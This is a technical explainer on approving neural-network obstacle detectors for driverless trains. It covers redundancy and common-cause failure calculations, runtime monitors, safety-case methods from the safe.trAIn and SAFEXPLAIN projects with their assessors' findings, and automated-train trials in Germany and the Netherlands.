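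The next step is to estimate how often each channel misclassifies an obstacle. Counting misses takes a huge sample if they are rare, so Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets a collector must buy to get every card in a series. Here the cards are classes of obstacle images that a channel treats alike. For the conventional channel, a class contains all images that take the same path through the program. For the network, the developers would calculate the classes with differential geometry. If class i appears with probability pᵢ, the expected number of images needed to cover all classes is

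E(X) = ∫₀^∞ [1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))] dx

Testers draw random images until they have covered every known class. If many images fit no class, the developers retrain the network and start again. Otherwise, the testers assume another class exists, made up of obstacles the network misses, and calculate how many more images they should need to find it. If they do not find it in those images, they conclude with a stated confidence that the known classes are complete.

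With 100 equally common classes, the formula gives 519 images. If a hidden class accounts for one obstacle in 10,000, the figure rises to about 10,000 images, and finding that class with 95% confidence takes about 30,000. The earlier 3/p rule gives the same number, so the method organises the search for gaps but does not seem to save many images.

Gleirscher and colleagues did not run this test on a real detector. They concluded from published reports that neither kind of channel currently achieves an error rate below 2%, and used 4% for each channel in their example.

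The developers need to show that the two channels fail independently. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and no link to each other. For the recognition software, the developers use an explanation method to mark the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test to check whether the two sets of pixels are related. If the sets are related, they retrain the network or change its structure.

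For the fourth step, they model the module as a continuous-time Markov chain, in which a system moves between states at given rates. Each cycle passes through sensing, recognition, communication and voting, any of which can fail. A model checker, a program that systematically examines the possible states, calculates the probability that the cycle ends with an unnoticed miss. The error rates of the two recognition programs stay in the result as variables, so anyone with better data can substitute their own values. At 4% per channel, a module misses 0.16% of obstacles (0.04 × 0.04). Faults in the sensors and the voter have no significant effect.

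Finally, they combine three modules, each with different training and different image-processing software. The train brakes unless all three report a clear track. If obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, the hazard rate is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The table compares this with smaller arrangements, using the same inputs.

| Arrangement | Probability of a miss | Dangerous failures per hour |
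|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Three modules (six channels) | 0.0000004% | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module. Its own inputs yield a different figure, but both are far above the limit. The full system is almost 300 times better than SIL 3 requires. The assumption of two encounters a day is also pessimistic, since it is about 400 times the rate of one in 5,000 hours used earlier.

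The calculation is appealing because each channel only has to be moderately good. To support a limit of 4% on one channel's error rate, a tester needs 74 encounters without a miss. Confirming the combined rate for all six channels directly would take more than 700 million encounters. The claim therefore rests on multiplying six error rates, which is valid only if the channels are independent. Gleirscher and colleagues add that EN 50129, in the edition they used, accepts redundancy only as a defence against random hardware faults. They rely on the American standard ANSI/UL 4600 instead.

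### When channels fail together

If two channels each miss 1% of people, each will miss 1,000 people in 100,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, the second channel will also miss 1% of the 1,000 people the first one missed, which leaves 10 people, or 0.01% of the total, whom neither detects.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a common cause. Both channels miss those 100 people. Each also misses 900 others, and by chance about 8 people are in both groups. Together the channels miss 108 people, or about 0.11%, almost eleven times as many as before. As a formula, with miss rate p and common share β,

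joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of misses common to all channels | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If 10% of a channel's misses are common to all channels, adding a third channel brings almost no improvement. The six-channel freight train is even more sensitive to this share. At two encounters a day, it would exceed the SIL 3 limit if more than 3 in 100,000 of a channel's misses were common to all six. At one encounter in 5,000 hours, the permissible share rises to 1.25%, which still seems very hard to demonstrate.

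Fog can create this dependence even when the channels have nothing in common. Suppose that each channel misses 0.5% of people in clear weather and half of them in fog, and that one encounter in a hundred happens in fog. Each channel's overall miss rate is then about 1%. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both channels miss the same person in about 0.25% of encounters, nearly all of them in fog. That is 25 times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two overall miss rates.

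Gleirscher and colleagues assume that the sensors will detect bad weather. In fog, successive images look identical and contain no discernible shapes, and in snow they resemble white noise. They expect at least one channel to report a fault, so that the train stops. This is plausible for dense fog. In thinner fog, the camera may still show the first 200 m of track clearly after a person at 400 m has disappeared. The image then contains many shapes, so the channel may not report a fault.

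Darkness affects two colour cameras in the same way, however different their software is. A thermal camera or a lidar removes this common cause but can introduce another, as in the earlier example of warm ballast at dusk. Fog also weakens a lidar's laser pulses. Radar is less affected by fog but does not detect people at long range.

Two networks with different structures can also share a gap in their training data. If both are trained on a data set with only 225 wheelchair labels, both may fail to recognise a wheelchair on its side. Separate data sets help only if they come from different places and were labelled in different ways. Conventional image processing has no training set, but its developers may have tuned it on the same recordings.

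Two channels can pass the test of essential pixels by relying on different parts of an image and still both fail when a man stands against an equally dark hedge. The test may also reject good channels, since two detectors that correctly find a person should both rely on the pixels that show him. A more direct approach is to test a pair of channels as one system and count the people both miss. Supporting a joint miss rate of 0.16% takes about 1,870 encounters without a joint miss, or 94 days at 20 staged encounters a day. That is feasible for one module but not for all six channels.

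### Monitors and their own errors

One type of out-of-distribution monitor detects inputs unlike the training data. It records which patterns of neuron activity occur during training and warns when a new image produces an unfamiliar one. The safety platform can then slow the train or ignore the affected channel.

A monitor, like a detector, can miss problems and raise false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) gives early figures for a monitor on a network that classifies traffic signs. On images like those in training, the monitor warned 4.58% of the time, and the network had misclassified the sign in 54.54% of these cases. False warnings therefore affected about 2% of all images. On a train processing ten images a second, that rate would produce a false warning roughly every five seconds. The monitor could raise an alarm only if a warning persists, but the train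 would keep moving in the meantime.

Because obstacles are so rare, even a far better monitor would produce mostly false warnings. Suppose it makes one judgement a minute and warns wrongly once in 1,000 judgements, or about every 17 hours. In the earlier example, a train's detector misses a person once in 500,000 hours. In that time, the monitor would give 30,000 false warnings. An operator could accept this if each warning made the train run more slowly for a minute, but would be unlikely to accept it if each one caused an emergency stop.

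In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that such monitors are designed to detect the wrong thing, because a detector can be right about an unusual image and wrong about a familiar one. A person in a kangaroo costume might set off the monitor even though the detector finds him. The man in front of the hedge might not set it off if the training images contain plenty of dark hedges. In experiments on widely used data sets, they found that very good out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety. They want developers to judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. For example, a monitor that caught 60% of a detector's misses would lower a miss rate of 1% to 0.4%, provided that it warned early enough for the train to stop.

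Drift monitors check for slower changes, such as an ageing camera or new vegetation along the line. They compare recent data with the data from approval, for instance the brightness of the images or the spread of confidence scores. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, a driverless train needs a monitor that detects in real time both a change in the data and a significant loss of performance. Published methods exist, but safe.trAIn did not apply them to its train, and it did not address monitoring the network's uncertainty. The project considered drift in what counts as an obstacle irrelevant, because people will not look different within the lifetime of a train.

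A loss of performance is hard to notice from real encounters because they are rare. The illustrative fleet of 200 trains meets 200 people a year and misses two of them. If the miss rate doubled, the fleet would miss four a year, and it would take years to distinguish that from bad luck. A drift monitor therefore has to measure how reliably the detector finds things it meets more often, such as people on platforms or mapped signal posts. This assumes that a decline there means a similar decline in detecting a child on the track at 400 m, and someone would have to test that assumption.

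### The SAFEXPLAIN railway case

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN, which ran from October 2022 to September 2025, tried to fit learned components into safety-critical designs for cars, spacecraft and trains. The research centre Ikerlan was responsible for the railway case, described in the project's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023). Deep-learning software detects people and obstacles on the track and in the way of the doors, estimates their position, and implements the safety function together with conventional safety software. The project also expected explanation methods to help diagnose faults in redundant channels while the train is running.

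The project's architectures differ in how much they rely on the network for safety. CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI*, which covers work up to March 2024, describes networks that only add safety information, networks that intervene in managing safety, and networks that carry out the safety function themselves. A detector that alone decides whether a GoA4 train brakes has the third role, which is the most demanding.

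SAFEXPLAIN's monitoring includes three checks. The first looks for data unlike the training set, such as a dog shown to a network trained only on people. The second looks for familiar inputs on which the network is unreliable. The third looks for images that contain too little information, for example because objects overlap. This last check might catch the man in front of the hedge, whom a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar data could miss.

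By March 2024, the partners had defined a development process for learned software and moved the case studies to their target computer. CORDIS reports that relevant bodies had assessed the process positively. insideHPC's *BSC's SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) announced that complete demonstrators, including one for rail, would follow in September 2025. In the same month, the project partner exida Development published a catalogue of scenarios for all three fields, *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025). An assessor could use these results to judge how a project was organised and which situations it considered.

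The CORDIS report gives no miss rate or hazard rate for the railway detector. Ikerlan simulated the inputs and outputs of the algorithms to avoid buying expensive equipment. Simulation is a sensible way to test whether the safety software reacts correctly when a network fails, but it cannot show how often fog makes the network and its monitors fail together.

### Stopping and remote driving

When a voter or monitor reports a problem, the simplest response is to stop. On a road, a sudden stop can cause accidents. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) reports simulations of hundreds of traffic scenes in which a remotely driven car loses its connection. Braking to a standstill at once led to high collision rates in cities. On a railway, a sudden stop is less dangerous for other traffic because the signalling keeps trains apart.

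Freight trains still have to brake carefully. *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (Funke, Haber and colleagues, 2026) explains in its freight chapter that the air brake takes effect with a delay along the train, so the wagons push and pull on each other. Typical couplings tolerate forces of up to 450 kN. In tank wagons, sudden braking can also set the liquid moving and destabilise the train.

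Funke and colleagues propose remote driving to clear the line after a stop. One supervisor watches several automatic trains, and if one cannot continue, a remote driver takes control of only that train. The driver might bring a freight train to the next depot at limited speed while ETCS continues to supervise it. An empty passenger train between station and yard may only need to reach the nearest station or depot, where local staff can take over.

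In *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling*, Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) report on 92 remotely driven runs in the Netherlands, about 750 km in total. The drivers sat in Utrecht, some 120 km from the train, and a safety driver was on board. The video usually arrived 150 to 200 milliseconds late, during which a train at 125 km/h travels 5 to 7 m. Delays were occasionally up to 1.2 seconds, during which a train at that speed travels 42 m. The train braked automatically if the connection failed for more than two seconds, during which it would travel another 69 m at 125 km/h.

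The connection failed repeatedly at one location during a nearby festival with 17,500 visitors. A crowd beside the line also makes it more likely that someone will walk onto the track, so the train could lose its fallback just when it needs it. Braakman and colleagues recommend looking into reserved network capacity and into temporary speed limits when the connection deteriorates. Funke and colleagues want the emergency brake to apply automatically whenever the connection is lost.

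Remote drivers also made mistakes they might not have made in the cab. One took a red signal for yellow, and the safety driver had to stop the train. Another failed to recognise a flashing yellow signal, which requires driving on sight. The cameras transmitted images quickly but made red and yellow hard to tell apart. Several drivers reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125, and said they could not feel the train's motion. The system was a prototype and the drivers were new to it, and Braakman and colleagues expect better cameras and screens to reduce such problems.

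Better equipment will not make the remote driver fully independent of the detector. A person can help when the network fails to recognise an object that is clearly visible in the image. But if fog, darkness or a dirty lens caused the failure, the remote driver sees similarly poor images. The common share in the formula for joint misses would then be large for remote driving.

A driver in the cab also answers the radio. Funke and colleagues require that someone always answer the dispatcher's calls to a train, including emergency alerts sent to all trains in an area. In the Dutch trial, these calls did not reach the remote desk, which was one reason for keeping a driver on board. The European specification still lists the routing of such calls as an open point, and Funke and colleagues consider it unacceptable to remove the driver until that is resolved.

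## Building and assessing the safety case

A developer's evidence for approval consists of test results, a redundancy calculation, monitors and a fallback plan, each covering only part of the risk of hitting someone. The safety case combines them into one argument that an independent safety assessor can check. The safe.trAIn project built an example safety case for a learned obstacle detector. Its assessors found the method promising but considered neither the argument nor the detector good enough for service.

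### From claim to test report

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the reasoning that connects them. For example, a test report is evidence, but it supports the claim that the system rarely enough fails to detect people only if someone explains why results from a test track should hold on the real line.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing this reasoning as a tree. Rectangles contain the claims, known as goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, which explain how a goal splits into smaller ones. Circles at the bottom contain the evidence, and boxes at the side hold definitions and assumptions. For a regional train that runs at 80 km/h and needs 400 m to stop, one branch might look like this:

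1. **Goal:** Missed persons are rare enough. A side box defines this as at most 1% of people on the track, and counts anyone the detector finds too late as missed.
2. **Strategy:** Argue separately for each set of conditions.
3. **Goal:** At dusk, the detector misses at most 1% of people.
4. **Strategy:** Infer the miss rate from staged encounters.
5. **Goals:** The detector found the dummy in time in all 299 encounters. The encounters resemble those on the line. The tested software is the version on the train.
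6. **Evidence:** A test report gives the software version and the distance at which the detector found each dummy.

The test report directly shows only that the detector found the dummies. To show that the encounters were realistic, the developer also needs data on how people on the line dress and behave. If every dummy wore an orange jacket, the claim at the top of the tree could be false even if the report were correct in every detail. The tree makes such a gap easier to find because the claim about realistic encounters would have no evidence under it.

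### General templates

Developers can build the safety case from existing templates. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, provides argument patterns for six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, and training, verifying and deploying the model. Zeller and colleagues credit it with connecting the hazards of the whole system to requirements on the model. For example, a developer would turn the hazard "the train does not brake for a person at dusk" into a detection requirement for the model, and then into a requirement for training images taken at dusk. AMLAS doesn't cover how this work fits into the engineering of the train.

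UL 4600, the American standard that Haxthausen and colleagues applied to their paper design, covers the whole autonomous product. It lists the topics a safety case must address but does not recommend methods, and it has no separate stages for developing a learned component. A developer could use UL 4600 to check whether the safety case addresses poor light, and AMLAS to organise the evidence about the network. Neither template covers the railway's own approval rules, so the developer must address them separately. In France, Tonk and colleagues have proposed a three-level method specifically for autonomous trains.

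Zeller and Schnitzer object that AMLAS is generic because it assumes no particular weaknesses of AI. A developer who follows it still has to know what tends to go wrong with neural networks.

### The 22 concerns of safe.trAIn

safe.trAIn therefore started from the known weaknesses. Sixteen partners under Siemens took part, including software companies, research institutes, two standards organisations and three TÜV inspection companies. They began in January 2022 and planned to finish in December 2024, but extended the project to March 2025 because test data arrived late. The detector had to find people on the track and large objects that could endanger the passengers. According to Meller and colleagues, the partners never intended to produce a complete safety case, only to show how one could work.

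They compiled 22 "AI safety concerns" from the research literature. These are underlying problems specific to AI that could make a system less safe. The table groups the concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer assign to each.

| Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (ODD) | Several kinds of evidence from the process for defining it |
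| Poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and documents |
| Biased data; inaccurate labels; insufficient data representation; unsuitable splitting into training and test data | Measurements of data quality, some of which experts must interpret |
| Over- or underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance and robustness tests, explanation methods |
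| Hardware problems | Tests on the target computer, including processing time |
| Integration problems | Established practice for safety-critical software |
| Too little transparency for users and others involved | Documentation and a user manual |
| Problems with operational data | Field tests, or shadow mode, in which the detector runs on a train in service but controls nothing |
| Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift | Not demonstrated |
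| Concept drift | Considered irrelevant |

The project could name a suitable kind of evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns, but this doesn't mean that its detector passed. For example, testing under operating conditions would address problems with operational data, but the project evaluated its detector mainly in a virtual test environment because test runs in normal rail traffic are difficult to arrange.

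### From a concern to a threshold

"Lack of robustness" is too vague to test. Schnitzer and colleagues developed a method for turning such a concern into something an assessor can check:

1. Select the concerns that matter for the application.
2. Split each one into specific goals.
3. Write "verifiable requirements" for each goal, which the developer either meets or does not meet.
4. Take measurements, and correct the data or the network until it meets the requirements.

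They tried this on the network that finds the train's own track. For robustness, this produced the tests described earlier, in which the network must reach a minimum score under each difficult condition listed in the ODD. The score measures how well the area the network marks as track overlaps with the correct area. The minimum score for each condition, such as dust on the lens, should reflect how often the condition occurs and how serious it is. Other requirements have no score. For example, to address the concern about poor model design, the developer might have to show that a set number of independent experts approved the reasons for each design choice.

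A requirement can be easy to check and still reveal little about safety. On straight, level track, the rails converge towards the horizon in the image, so distant track takes up very few pixels. If the nearest visible track is at distance d, the share of the track area that lies beyond distance D is

(d/D)²

With d = 10 m, the track beyond 100 m makes up 1% of the area. A detector that found no track beyond 100 m could therefore reach an overlap of 99%, although a train relying on it could stop in time only at speeds up to about 38 km/h. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that, for reasons like this, a fixed threshold for one component can create false confidence. They want experts in safety, AI and railways to judge together what each result means for the whole train.

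### A pipeline that produces evidence

The project wrote its safety case at two levels. For the whole system, it kept the structure of EN 50129 and added AI-specific aspects, the results for each component, and a table of the steps required in each phase of the AI's life cycle. For the learned components, it used GSN trees based on the concerns.

The overall argument relies on five "pillars":

- A development process that deals with every concern
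- Different sensors and algorithms that back each other up
- An understanding of why the system makes its decisions
- Tests
- Monitoring in service

Meller and colleagues expect the pillars to compensate for each other's weaknesses. For instance, monitoring might catch a situation that the tests left out.

Much of the evidence has to be produced again whenever the network changes, so the partners automated part of the work. For example, when a developer changes a training setting for the track detector, the software loads the stored test data, runs the new version and calculates the metrics. It then sends the results to nLoop, a tool from the project partner Edge Case Research. nLoop compares them with the thresholds, generates a validation report and updates the affected part of the safety case. The partners demonstrated automatic reports for the track detector and a module that merges sensor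 data, but not for the person detector.

Some of the test data came from a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, where a Siemens test vehicle approached dummies of people and cars, and the rest came from simulation. The testers described each scenario in words, set ranges for its parameters, and then chose exact values. For example, they might start with "a person near the track at dusk", set a distance of 50 to 400 m and a brightness of 1 to 2,000 lux, and then test at 250 m and 40 lux.

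Even the development process cannot be fully automated. Software can generate some of the documentation, but people still have to review the model's design. Some data quality measurements also produce three-dimensional charts that an expert must interpret.

### What the project could not show

The four concerns without sufficient evidence all weaken the claim that the test encounters resemble those on the line.

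If some of the 299 encounters at dusk are simulated, the developer must show that the detector responds to simulated people as it does to real ones. The project had only a theoretical argument for this. It also had no method for finding the corner cases in its ODD, so it could not determine how many remained untested.

Uncertainty has several causes, which need different remedies. A person in the rain at 400 m may be so blurred that more training would not help, and the train would need a better sensor. A wheelchair on its side may be clearly visible but unfamiliar to the network, in which case more training data could help. The train may also have left its ODD and need to slow down. Meller and colleagues say that a core principle of the architecture is to pass uncertainty estimates from the sensors through to the final decision. But Zeller and Schnitzer report that the project did not address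 how to show that uncertainty is under control.

Data drift is a gradual change in the images. The project did not apply any of the drift monitors described earlier to its train. Until someone does, a test report can support the claim only for the conditions at the time of the test.

### Whether concept drift is irrelevant

Concept drift occurs when the correct answer for the same image changes. The project dismissed it because people will not change within the lifetime of a train, and this argument is convincing for people. A person on the track will still be an obstacle in 2050. New clothes or mobility aids would change the images but not the correct answer, so they count as data drift.

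It is less convincing for objects. Meller and colleagues leave the operator to decide which objects the train must react to. Suppose an operator lets its trains run over small branches, then requires them to brake for such branches after one damages a train. A branch looks the same as before, but the correct response has changed. A programmer can change the rule if the network recognises branches and ordinary software decides how to react, but a network that has learned to treat branches as background needs retraining.

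In an earlier paper on the same project, Zeller and colleagues named new legislation as a reason to retrain and wanted monitoring in service to detect concept drift. It would be safer to keep concept drift on the list of concerns, with a short argument covering people and a procedure for handling changes in the rules.

### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland helped to define the requirements for the safety case and then assessed the finished example as a trial. Röhrig (2025) reports the results in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*. In a real approval, a company that had helped to set the project's requirements would hardly count as independent. The assessment started late because the final safety case was available only towards the end of the project.

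Röhrig accepts that Regulation 402/2013, EN 50126 and EN 50129 apply unchanged to the functions of the whole train, even if some components are learned. He also defends using event trees instead of the risk matrix from ATO-RISK. The matrix gives credit for barriers, which can include regular inspections. Inspections can find worn parts, but they leave any gap in a network's training unchanged.

He is stricter about the software. A learned detector conflicts with more of EN 50716 than the table that advises against machine learning, because the developer also cannot carry out many of the required activities or produce the required documents. Developers can borrow measures from other standards, such as ISO/PAS 8800, but they must show in each case that these are effective enough for the required safety integrity level (SIL). In safe.trAIn, they did not fully manage this. Röhrig found several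 weaknesses:

- The reasons for the acceptance criteria and thresholds were not convincing.
- Heat maps of what influenced the network left too much to personal interpretation.
- The tests were too limited to show that they were representative and statistically significant.
- Nobody had examined whether the software tools used to develop the network were reliable.
- It was unclear whether the combined components performed better than the individual ones.

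Tools matter more in machine learning than in conventional development. TÜV NORD Systems' *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* explains that the function results from a training process that depends on tools, rather than from explicit programming. For example, if a conversion program shifts all the labels a few pixels to the left, the network learns the shift. The test scores still look normal if the test labels are shifted too.

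Röhrig also states that the project considered dissimilar detection paths but did not implement them, while Meller and colleagues describe such paths as part of the safety architecture. Both accounts may be right if the paths were in the design but not in the tested system. In that case, the redundancy pillar had little practical evidence to support it.

TÜV NORD reports that the detector fell short of the required 600 m range, which would let a train stop from about 100 km/h with the brake values used earlier. Röhrig and Walter's *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* (2025), a summary of the TÜV Rheinland results, concludes that the detector's test performance rules out the intended use. The summary gives no miss rate to compare with the 1% target.

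Meller and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer, Siemens Mobility, give a more favourable account. They report that the assessment found the approach plausible and easy to follow, with reservations because the system was a prototype, and that the technical concepts had been validated in realistic scenarios. Röhrig agrees that the general method is promising. But Siemens Mobility hopes to sell driverless trains, so the assessors' account deserves more weight on whether the detector and its safety case were good enough.

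The assessors' most useful addition to the safety case is a new part they call "Section 2½". In the technical safety report under EN 50129, Section 2 shows that the system works correctly and Section 3 deals with the effects of faults. A detector's failure to spot a man in dark clothes fits neither section, because the detector doesn't work correctly but has no fault. Section 2½ covers such uncertainties, in particular dangerous failures that testers have found but developers cannot correct without unwanted side effects. The developer has to disclose these failures and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

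Assessors of conventional software mostly check whether the developer has followed the rules, but Röhrig expects assessors of a learned detector to judge an individual argument. The result depends heavily on their expertise, so two competent assessors could reach different verdicts on the same train.

### How far to trust the argument

Zeller and Schnitzer concede that the list of 22 concerns may be incomplete and recommend adding to it when an application reveals new ones. They compare it with established methods of identifying hazards, which also start from lists. The comparison is fair, but lists of conventional railway hazards draw on many decades of accidents, whereas learned detectors have hardly any operating history on main lines. The assessment also exposed a gap in the list, which does not name faulty development tools as a concern.

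Splitting a concern into goals can also leave things out, such as the combinations of conditions that the ODD taxonomy misses. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say it exists in any top-down safety case. They also stress that their method does not estimate how likely the system is to cause harm, so even a perfect score on all 22 concerns would not replace the calculation behind the 1% target.

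Thresholds depend on expert judgement, and experts can disagree by a large factor. Meller and colleagues cite Hinzen for a driver error probability of 1%, while Braband and colleagues cite the same author for 0.2% with clearly recognisable obstacles. The two teams may have had different conditions in mind, but ruling out a miss rate of 0.2% takes about five times as many test encounters as ruling out 1%. Schnitzer and colleagues argue that a mixed team should set each threshold in advance. This stops developers from adjusting the threshold to suit the result, but the chosen value may still be wrong.

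The assessor's confidence in the whole argument also affects the risk. Suppose that an assessor is 90% sure the argument is sound. If it is, the detector misses 1% of people. If it is not, perhaps because the dummies were unrealistic, the detector misses 30%. The expected miss rate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

Most of the expected miss rate comes from doubt about whether the argument is sound. Even if a sound argument meant a miss rate of only 0.5%, the assessor would have to be more than 98% sure the argument was sound to keep the expected rate below 1%. Staging more encounters with the same dummies would hardly reduce that doubt. A different kind of evidence, such as recordings of real people beside the line, would reduce it more.

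The five pillars answer this objection well if they are independent, because each provides a different kind of evidence. But they all depend on the same ODD, so a condition missing from it may be missing from all five.

### Retraining after approval

Zeller and colleagues expect developers to update a learned detector throughout its life, since no training set covers every corner case. So far, railway companies have updated safety-critical software only every few months or years, because each new assessment takes a long time.

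An approval is based on evidence about a particular version of the software. Once the developer installs new weights, the train no longer runs the version that was tested, so the old test report does not support the claims that depend on it. The company must then judge again whether the change is significant under Regulation 402/2013. The interoperability directive also requires a new authorisation if a change could reduce the vehicle's overall level of safety, and nobody can rule that out by inspecting the new weights.

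The assessor needs to compare individual encounters as well as total scores, because a new version can have a better total and still miss dummies that the old one detected. Suppose that the old version misses 10 of 1,000 dummies and the new one misses 6. If the new version detects all 10 that the old one missed, its 6 misses are all new failures, and they might all be child dummies.

The safe.trAIn pipeline would make this comparison quick. Meller and colleagues report that, after a change to the model, the pipeline can update all the related safety analyses and test results consistently. However, each version also needs fresh encounters, so that the developers do not adapt the network to the test. Collecting 299 encounters takes 15 days, so covering 12 sets of conditions takes 180 days, and a developer could complete only two full campaigns a year. The pipeline cannot replace the independent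 assessment or the field tests. Zeller and colleagues want each new version to run in shadow mode before it controls the train.

Meanwhile, the old version may have a known defect. Suppose a developer finds that the detector often misses wheelchairs, and needs six months to retrain it and have it reassessed. In that time, the illustrative fleet of 200 trains would meet about 100 people on the track. Installing the new version early would expose them to failures nobody has looked for, while keeping the old one would leave wheelchair users at risk. The operator could instead slow the trains near stations and level crossings, where wheelchair users are most likely to be on the track. This would need its own safety justification but no change to the neural network.

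## Trials on real trains and what they prove

Since 2025, trains with obstacle detection have driven themselves in trials in Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Italy. In every trial, people on board or a closed site protected against detector failure. The German developers also planned to keep machine learning out of the safety functions. The Dutch and Czech trials provide more evidence about learned detectors because a neural network could make the train brake, but the published results contain few measurements.

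### AutomatedTrain in Germany

AutomatedTrain ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42.6 million from the German economics ministry. DB InfraGO and eight partners set out to automate the work a driver does before and after passenger service, which is to prepare the train, drive it from the siding to its first platform and later park it.

At the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, a Siemens Mireo checked its own systems, drove itself from a siding to the platform, stopped and returned. It travelled at up to 40 km/h, a speed from which a train needs only about 110 m to stop. The partners also arranged live runs in Berlin-Spandau during the InnoTrans trade fair in September 2026. A safety driver was on board throughout, so "driverless" here means that nobody operated the controls.

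The partners made the detector's task as small as they could. The train carried no passengers, the route had no level crossings, and ETCS kept other trains away. The software divides the space ahead into zones, each with a fixed reaction, such as sounding the horn or braking. An emergency brake command goes directly to the vehicle's control system and bypasses the ETCS unit, which saves time and leaves less to approve. After a stop, staff in the control centre decide whether the train sets off again, because the partners think a person can currently judge the scene faster and more reliably than the system.

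In December 2025, before the vehicle tests, Digitale Schiene Deutschland said that because of current standards, the partners had planned no safety-relevant function that relied on AI or machine learning. The system therefore does not classify objects and treats everything on the track alike. Neither Digitale Schiene Deutschland nor Siemens mentions a change to this plan in its account of the results.

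This decision makes approval easier, since an assessor can check a rule such as "brake for anything in this zone" without having to judge what a network has learned. However, the train would probably stop for a branch just as it would for a child. Such stops are tolerable for an empty train near its depot, but on a full regional train at 100 km/h they would affect far more people. That train would also need to detect obstacles from much further away. AutomatedTrain is therefore good evidence that a driverless depot run is technically possible, but it doesn't show how to certify a learned detector.

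Codewerk, one of the partners, developed AI engineering tools to generate tests for the onboard computer's software, aiming to cut the testing effort by more than half. CENELEC's advice against machine learning does not strictly apply to such tools.

Bosch installed its own detector on a second train, a Class 430 of the Stuttgart S-Bahn, and ran it in shadow mode on the ordinary network. It used nearly the same hardware as the Mireo but different software. This was the part of the project that exposed a detector to everyday railway scenes, including crowded platforms and whatever happened to be beside the line.

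Shadow mode works well for counting false alarms, because each one marks a place where the train would have braked unnecessarily. Misses are harder to count because they leave no alarm to investigate. If the detector overlooks a person who then steps off the track, someone has to search the recorded images to find the miss. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports that Bosch's system collected data in Stuttgart but gives no number of false alarms or misses.

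### What TÜV Süd assessed

TÜV Süd, the project's independent safety assessor, examined the system architecture and the requirements specification. EN 50126 has twelve phases, and the partners had developed both under the first five, which end before anyone builds the system.

| Part of the project | How far it got | Independent assessment reported |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and requirements | Complete specification | Yes, by TÜV Süd |
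| Mireo's driverless runs and reactions to obstacles | Tests and live demonstrations | No |
| Bosch's detector in Stuttgart | Shadow mode | No |
| Safe onboard computer for detection software | Specification only | No |
| Diagnosis of sensor faults | Laboratory prototype | No |

The partners verified and validated the functions they had built, first in the laboratory and then on the trains. This is normal engineering practice, but it means the developers were judging their own work. TÜV Süd's assessment supports the claim that the partners set the right requirements for the system. Whether the Mireo meets those requirements reliably enough is still to be determined in the later phases.

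In Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, Marc Ludwig, who heads Siemens Mobility's rail infrastructure business, says the project demonstrates that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems. But Siemens' boundary conditions for the trial include a "protected environment". Siemens also says its safety platform, AVVO, brings the train to a safe state after any malfunction, but a detector can miss a person without malfunctioning.

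### A neural network at the brakes in the Netherlands

The most detailed trial results come from R2DATO, the EU-funded automation project that also produced the small data set described earlier. Between June and September 2025, Dutch Railways (NS) and the manufacturer CAF completed 49 automatic runs totalling about 392 km between Hengelo and Enschede, on a line also used by other passenger and freight trains. A safety driver, a test supervisor and a test leader were on board.

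The collision avoidance system distinguished three areas. If a person was on the track or within 0.5 m of it, the train had to stop. If the person was up to 1.5 m away, it only had to slow down. In tests in the Amersfoort yard, the train stopped for a figure within 0.5 m of the track. It slowed down for a figure in the outer area and accelerated again after passing it.

The team put a mannequin on a shunting track in Enschede and drove a train towards it at 20 km/h, in daylight and dry weather. They also used buffer stops and parked trains as obstacles. At first, problems with the collision avoidance system and its integration forced the safety driver to intervene as the train approached obstacles. After the team fixed these problems, the train stopped at least 15 m short. Braakman and colleagues report no missed obstacles in these tests. The system did raise false alarms for people standing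 behind the safety line on platforms, and for trains on the next track in curves.

The team made at least ten runs with the mannequin. Ten encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. The mannequin wore an adult-sized reflective vest to represent a yard worker, so the runs did not test detection of a child or a man in dark clothes.

Range is a more serious limit than the number of runs. With the train's own braking rate of 1.1 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, Braakman and colleagues calculate these distances:

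| Speed | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 247 m |

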